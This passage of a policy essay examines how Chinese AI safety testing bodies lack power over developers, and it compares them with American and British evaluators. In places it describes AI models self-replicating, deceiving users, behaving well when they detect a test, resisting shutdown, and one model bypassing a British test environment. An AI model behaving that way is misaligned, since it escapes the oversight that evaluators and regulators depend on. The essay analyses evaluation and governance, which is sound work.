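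Competition limits what one careful company can achieve. If Zhipu withholds a model but Moonshot publishes one with similar abilities, an attacker can download Moonshot's, so Zhipu loses some sales without protecting the public much. A common rule, or an agreement among all the leading developers, would reduce this problem. Most of these developers signed the 2024 pledge, but it set no shared limit on what they could release.

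### Would more chips mean more safety work?

Developers told Graylin that a shortage of computing power leads laboratories to cut corners. They concluded that the United States would let them have more computing power if it were serious about safety. This is right only if the shortage is limiting their safety tests now and the companies are willing to use additional computing power for tests.

Computing power does not seem to limit simple tests much. The 1,000 self-copying trials in the university example cost 12,000 yuan. A company could repeat that series a hundred times for 1.2 million yuan, about 0.06% of MiniMax's adjusted loss in 2025. Ten attempts to retrain a large model, at about 1.3 million yuan each, would cost less than 1% of that loss. These sums assume that processors are available to rent. When a company has none to spare, as Moonshot did in July, even a small test displaces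 a customer. Training the same large model in several ways to see which version deceives users least could take up a substantial part of a start-up's capacity. The argument that computing power limits safety research is therefore stronger for research on training than for tests of finished models.

American developers have more chips than Chinese ones, but the extra capacity has not freed them from the fear of falling behind. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. No company scored above C- for existential safety.

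American developers nevertheless do more safety testing than Chinese ones, and AI Frontiers described Chinese work on evaluation and safeguards as far less mature. This difference is consistent with the idea that more computing power helps safety work. But American companies also have more revenue, more specialist staff and more independent groups watching them, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of computing power.

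Differences among Chinese companies count against the argument. Alibaba runs a large cloud business and has far more computing power than a start-up, yet its 2025 report left out catastrophic risks. Zhipu, which has much less, delayed a release. These are only two companies, and they acted more than a year apart, but the comparison suggests that a manager's willingness to wait matters at least as much as computing power.

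A better test of the companies' argument may be under way. In May 2026 the American government approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips by about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to a Reuters report cited by Fudan University. If the chips arrive, researchers could compare these companies with similar ones that received none, provided they knew how many processor-hours each company spent on tests for severe risks before and after the delivery. The companies' argument would look much stronger if those hours rose as a share of the total. If the share stayed the same, testing would still have grown in line with total computing use, but so would the abilities being tested.

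## Testing bodies without power over developers

A company can choose which safety tests to run on its own models and which results to publish. To correct for those choices, outside evaluators need four powers that let them get access to the model in time and act on what they find.

- With access before release, evaluators can test a model while the developer can still change it.
- With access to internal data, they can examine the model's weights, the activity inside it as it answers, and versions saved during training.
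- With a right to publish, they can name the model and report its results without the developer's consent.
- With the ability to delay a release, they can make the developer wait until it has dealt with a fault.

Suppose a company has built an agent that copies itself to another server in one trial out of fifty. If evaluators have time for only 30 trials, they have a 55% chance of seeing no copying. With 200 trials, the chance falls to about 2%. Even then, the agent might behave well because it has detected the test, which internal data could help to reveal. And if the evaluators confirm the fault the day before launch, the company can still go ahead unless they can stop the launch or warn its customers.

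Public evidence gives the following picture of four Chinese bodies, though private arrangements may go further.

| Body | Access before release | Internal data | Publishing | Delaying a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA | None, since the network does not test models | None | Statements and commitments, but no test results | No |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Its own models; others if the developer agrees | Its own models and open weights; others if the developer agrees | Yes, including results for rivals' models | Its own models only |
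| CAICT | If the developer agrees | Open weights; others if the developer agrees | Certificates and results, mostly without model names | No, though it can withhold a certificate |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | If the developer agrees | Open weights; others if the developer agrees | Benchmarks and research | No |

Paul Triolo, Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory can legally demand unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its results automatically affect regulatory approval. Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, said that Chinese rules do not require regular red-teaming of frontier models and depend mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government (ChinAI, 2026). The CAC can hold up a public launch through its filing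 procedure, but it uses that power mostly over concerns about content.

### How CnAISDA was formed

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, at a summit that China attended. Singer and colleagues trace the first open discussion of a Chinese institute to June 2024, when Chinese panellists welcomed the idea at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. A month later, the Third Plenum called for AI safety oversight, which encouraged some people who hoped for a government institute.

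Several groups then put themselves forward. New institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent a Chinese AI safety institute. Zeng Yi had already announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. In September he showed a slide at the United Nations about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he presented as roughly equivalent to a foreign AI safety institute. He later took charge of the Beijing institute, which does similar work for the city.

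The government had no obvious candidate. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* compared Chinese bodies that October with the three main functions of the British and American institutes: technical research and evaluation, standards, and international cooperation. CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy each did some work in all three areas. If the government had chosen one, the others would probably have lost standing, along with the ministries and cities behind them. With a network, it could include them all and put off deciding who should regulate frontier models. Canada, France and India had also divided the role among existing organisations.

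CnAISDA opened in February 2025 at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. Until then, China's place in the national institutes' joint testing exercises had been uncertain, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?*. On its website, the new network described itself as "representing China". Its English name puts safety before development and its Chinese name reverses the order, which Singer and colleagues suggest was because the founders were addressing two audiences.

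One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, had done little work on AI. It is an institute under the industry ministry and coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association. It may have joined to provide administrative support, or to represent industry among people worried about safety.

#### What the network lacked

In mid-2025, CnAISDA had no staff, research teams or budget of its own. Its website was only in English, and its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua University. The British institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year (about $68 million) and more than 100 full-time staff, Singer and colleagues report. That is up to £500,000 per person, which can pay for computing power as well as salaries.

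The comparison exaggerates China's shortage, because CnAISDA's members have their own engineers and money. But those engineers have other work, and their directors decide how much of it concerns safety, while the British institute's staff don't have to finish a product before working on safety.

CnAISDA's legal status was also unclear. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister and the network's main public advocate, wrote that it had government support. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission later confirmed this, according to AI Frontiers. Neither statement made clear which ministry, if any, supervises the network. If British testers found a severe fault in a Chinese model, they could call the number at Tsinghua. The academics there know senior officials and could pass the warning on, but they could not order the developer to do anything.

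As of mid-2026, the network still did not test models, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*. It seemed to have good relations with leading Chinese developers, but not the close working contact that American government testers have with American companies. There is no public sign that it has since gained a budget, permanent staff or a clearer legal status.

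Its members have changed more. CAICT added frontier risks to its benchmark in February 2026, and TC260 set up its AI safety working group in March. At the Shanghai conference in July, Triolo saw the member institutes, standards bodies and developers working together in technical workshops and in talks with foreigners.

### What Chinese evaluators have found

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025, together with an analysis of Chinese and foreign models. The analysis covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, AI research without human control, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

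The framework has two kinds of threshold. A model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If it crosses a "red line", its developer should suspend development or deployment. No model in the 2025 analysis crossed a red line.

| Risk area | Position relative to the yellow line |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks; AI research without human control | No model crossed it |
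| Self-replication; strategic deception | Most stayed below it, but some reasoning models crossed it |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most crossed it |
| Biological and chemical risks | The testers could not rule out that most had crossed it |

AI Frontiers described this as a significant step, because Chinese researchers had previously paid little attention to risks such as strategic deception. The laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's testing software, which makes it easier for foreign teams to repeat the tests. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the choice of risks and the methods were both moving closer to British and American practice.

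The biological result shows why authority matters even when the testing is good. The testers had not shown whether the models were dangerous or safe. With that result, the release goes ahead if evaluators must prove danger before a developer has to act, but waits for more tests if the developer must prove safety. A laboratory can describe the uncertainty, but only someone with power over the release can decide who has to resolve it.

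Results also go out of date quickly. In late 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and two partners published PACEbench, a test of whether models can attack realistic computer networks. Concordia AI reports that the seven models tested managed some simple tasks but did much worse in complex networks, and none got past real defences. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a test environment run by the British institute, according to The Straits Times. The two tests measured different things, but the earlier result would have given officials little warning of the later one.

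#### CAICT's voluntary tests

CAICT invites companies to register, tests their products and issues certificates. It scheduled its 2026 tests for June and July. Jeffrey Ding of ChinAI had earlier judged that, of three Chinese evaluations, CAICT's was the best for regular updates, partly because CAICT works with an industry alliance to bring companies in.

In 2025, CAICT rated 15 open-source coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek, and classed two of them as high-risk. The models resisted only 53.7% of requests to rewrite code for harmful purposes and fewer than 40% of more sophisticated attempts to trick them. These findings are useful, and CAICT did not need the companies' permission to run the models because anyone could download them.

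ChinAI notes, however, that CAICT reports most of its results without names. A hospital choosing between the 15 coding models might learn that two were high-risk, but not which two. Unless it tested the models itself, it could not avoid those two, and their developers would lose no sales. Companies may be more willing to register when a bad result stays anonymous, so CAICT may be giving up some public pressure in return for access.

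Voluntary registration can also make the industry look safer than it is. If ten companies have agents and the three with the weakest safeguards do not register, CAICT could report that every agent it tested had passed. CAICT also tests only once a year, so a certificate from the summer 2026 tests would not have covered GLM-5.3, which Zhipu launched in August.

CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, released in February 2026, covers deception, loss of control, models' self-awareness, misuse in dangerous fields, agents, and the use of AI in sectors such as energy and transport. But Concordia AI points out that the categories CAICT announced for the first half of the year included only part of this list. A company could pass every test available then without learning whether its model resists shutdown. The first results covered agents that run on personal devices. These agents seldom produced harmful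 content, but many failed to refuse unsafe tasks reliably.

#### ForesightSafety Bench

The Beijing institute works on many of the subjects that CAICT has been slow to test. Triolo says its ForesightSafety Bench covers agent autonomy, AI in scientific research, robots, and catastrophic and existential risks.

Even without legal force, such a benchmark can influence developers if buyers or regulators begin to ask for its scores. It has less influence over unreleased models, because a company that expects a poor score can keep its model from the institute until launch. If the company never publishes the weights, the institute can do little more than prompt the model and examine its answers.

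### When a laboratory tests its rivals

Shanghai AI Laboratory trains its own InternLM language models and runs OpenCompass, a platform where it compares models from many developers on hundreds of benchmarks. Triolo attributes the lab's skill to this experience. People who have trained a large model know how safety training changes its other abilities, how settings affect its answers, and how test questions can leak into training data.

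The same arrangement creates a conflict of interest. In this invented example, the laboratory and a rival have different weaknesses.

| Model | Fails cyber tests | Fails deception tests | Overall, if cyber counts for 75% | Overall, if deception counts for 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's | 10% | 30% | 15% | 25% |
| The rival's | 30% | 10% | 25% | 15% |

Whoever sets the weight of each test decides which model looks safer, even if every test is run honestly. The laboratory could also train its model on questions similar to those it plans to use. There is no public evidence that it has done either, but a rival with a bad score would have reason to suspect it.

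Suspicion matters most for unreleased models. Alibaba would take a commercial risk if it gave the weights of its next model to a laboratory that builds competing ones. The laboratory could reduce that risk by separating its evaluators from its developers and having another tester evaluate its own models. It could also publish its scoring rules in advance. For open-weight models, outsiders can repeat the tests and check the score.

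Zhou Bowen's position adds to the problem. He runs the laboratory, which develops its own models and evaluates competitors' models, and he chairs the TC260 group that writes AI safety standards for both. His expertise is a good reason to involve him in the standards, but a company that disputes a test result would want someone else to hear the appeal.

CAICT doesn't build a leading model, but it has a different conflict of interest. It manages the industry alliance that many developers belong to, and it needs them to keep registering for its tests. Its parent ministry is also responsible for promoting the industry. These ties give CAICT less reason to name companies that fail its tests.

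The independence of Chinese testing bodies will matter more if other countries are to accept their results. A foreign regulator might accept CAICT's test of Alibaba's model more readily than Shanghai AI Laboratory's test of its own model. At the first meeting of the TC260 group in March, Zhou proposed exploring mutual recognition of tests. Alvin Graylin heard support at the Shanghai conference for an international evaluation standard modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Singapore has already worked with the Beijing Academy on red-teaming, although the academy's place on the US Entity List makes similar work with Americans harder.

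### One authority or several specialised bodies

A single evaluator with legal powers would make clear who must examine a dangerous model and who is to blame if nobody does. It could set one method for all developers, protect their secrets under one set of rules and give foreign institutes a counterpart, and it would have no models of its own to favour.

Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, have proposed something close to this for open-source AI. They argue that open-source models don't urgently need regulation yet, but that a jump in capability could change this. China lacks good ways to assess the models' risks, track where copies spread and check foreign models for backdoors. They recommend a permanent assessment centre that would bring together companies, safety experts and regulators and unify their methods. Concordia AI describes the proposal as notably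 concrete, particularly on limiting the spread of highly capable models. Because companies would take part, the centre would still need rules to keep them from judging their own products.

The Chinese government often relies on overlapping bodies for strategic technologies, and Triolo cites semiconductors, quantum technology and biotechnology as examples. He thinks foreigners who kept looking for China's AI safety institute were therefore probably asking the wrong question. He sees the bodies working on AI safety specialising, even within the city of Beijing. Tsinghua's governance institute works on international standards and ways to rate a developer's safety practices, while Zeng's group studies the more extreme risks.

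Having several testing bodies also protects research from the mistakes of any one of them. CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority in 2025, but the Beijing institute and the Shanghai laboratory continued to work on it. If CAICT had been the only authority, its ranking could have decided what the whole country tested. A single authority under a ministry that promotes industry might also be less independent than several bodies with different sponsors.

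The specialisation of these bodies is evidence against the complaint that China lacks expertise, but it doesn't give any of them power over a developer. Triolo accepts this, writing that China still has to combine their strengths into a trusted national capacity for independent evaluation, and that the Shanghai laboratory does not act as a national authority. He therefore disagrees with supporters of a single institute mostly about where the scientists should work.

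The two positions can be combined if several laboratories do the testing and one regulator has the power to order access and delay a release. The CAC's filing system already works roughly this way for content. China has laboratories to test for frontier risks, but no institution has a clear duty to decide whether a release should be delayed because of them.

Asia Society expects that government talks with the United States on AI could lead Beijing to concentrate testing in a smaller group of CnAISDA members with more power, and it would welcome that change. But a body that Beijing chose mainly to talk to Americans might still have no authority within China.

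### From a finding to an order

If evaluators at a state laboratory confirmed two weeks before launch that the agent in the earlier example copies itself in one trial out of fifty, they could report the fault to several parts of the government.

| Body | What it could do | Why it might not act |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Hold up a public launch through the filing | The agent may be for internal or business use, and its answers may break no content rule |
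| Industry ministry | Treat the fault as a software vulnerability and press the company to fix it | The fault may not fit the vulnerability rules, and the ministry wants the industry to grow |
| Ministry of Public Security | Enforce network-security law | No attack has happened yet |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Influence investment and national plans | It is not mainly a technical agency |
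| Foreign Ministry | Warn other governments | It cannot direct the agencies that regulate AI at home |

Each body has a plausible reason to leave the problem to another. In two weeks, the evaluators could write to all of them, but the agencies might not have time to agree on who should answer. Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who understand the models best have no power to give orders, and those with that power lack the skills to judge the models.

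Who hears a warning also depends on which agency receives it. The CAC is part of a system overseen by Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff and one of the seven members of the party's top leadership, so Asia Society expects warnings from the CAC to reach the top quickly. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, who manages industrial policy, oversees the industry ministry. An evaluator with good contacts at the CAC might therefore get a faster response than one who found a worse fault but reported it to the industry ministry.

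China's response to OpenClaw shows that divided agencies can still act. The industry ministry issued a warning through its vulnerability database on 5 February 2026, weeks before CNCERT and the Ministry of State Security issued theirs, and TC260 drafted a guide to using the agent safely. But OpenClaw was already in wide use, and each agency could respond within its existing duties, mostly by advising users and cloud providers. None of them had to decide whether to stop a Chinese company from releasing an agent that had not yet harmed anyone.

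In November 2025 an expert group led by Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge proposed stronger international arrangements, with shared testing tools and emergency procedures that include halting deployment when evaluators identify a catastrophic risk. The group belonged to the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, so the regulator could easily have seen the proposal. However, official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI, according to Concordia AI.

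### Voluntary access abroad

The American government's main evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also depends on developers' consent. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let it test advanced models, but it cannot license a model or stop a release. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing models with advanced cyber abilities. That would be enough time for the Tsinghua team's 1,000 self-copying trials, which take about two days, but developers may refuse. The British institute likewise has no legal power to demand an unreleased model.

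CAISI does not control its own publications either. According to Asia Society, officials reportedly told CAISI in June to pause its public evaluation reports while the government carried out the order. In April, the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. A formal place in government gives an evaluator staff and contacts, but it also exposes it to political pressure.

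American evaluators differ from Chinese ones mainly in how much access developers voluntarily give them. CAISI's testers work regularly with the leading American developers. Since April 2024, American nuclear security officials have also tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting and worked with the company to build a tool that detects dangerous nuclear requests. Anthropic had a reason to cooperate because it gained expertise that it could not easily hire. Chinese testing bodies do not appear to have similar links with the security services, so they have less to offer a developer that wants help with a sensitive risk.

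Voluntary access is least reliable when a company has the most to lose. For example, a company may accept testers for a routine model but turn them away when a rival is about to launch. In September 2026, Anthropic was calling for independent monitors inside AI companies, which China had not proposed. CNA describes China's approach as a mix of developer duties, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing.

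The mandatory standard for AI agents could give some of that testing legal force. Brian Tse of Concordia AI says it would be the first of its kind in the world, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Its effect on evaluators will depend on who has to run the tests. If companies may assess themselves, as they do for the content filing, CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory may gain customers but no authority. If an agent must pass an outside test before it goes on sale, a tester could delay its release by failing it. Companies could then look for the most lenient tester, unless a regulator assigned the testers or rechecked some of their results.
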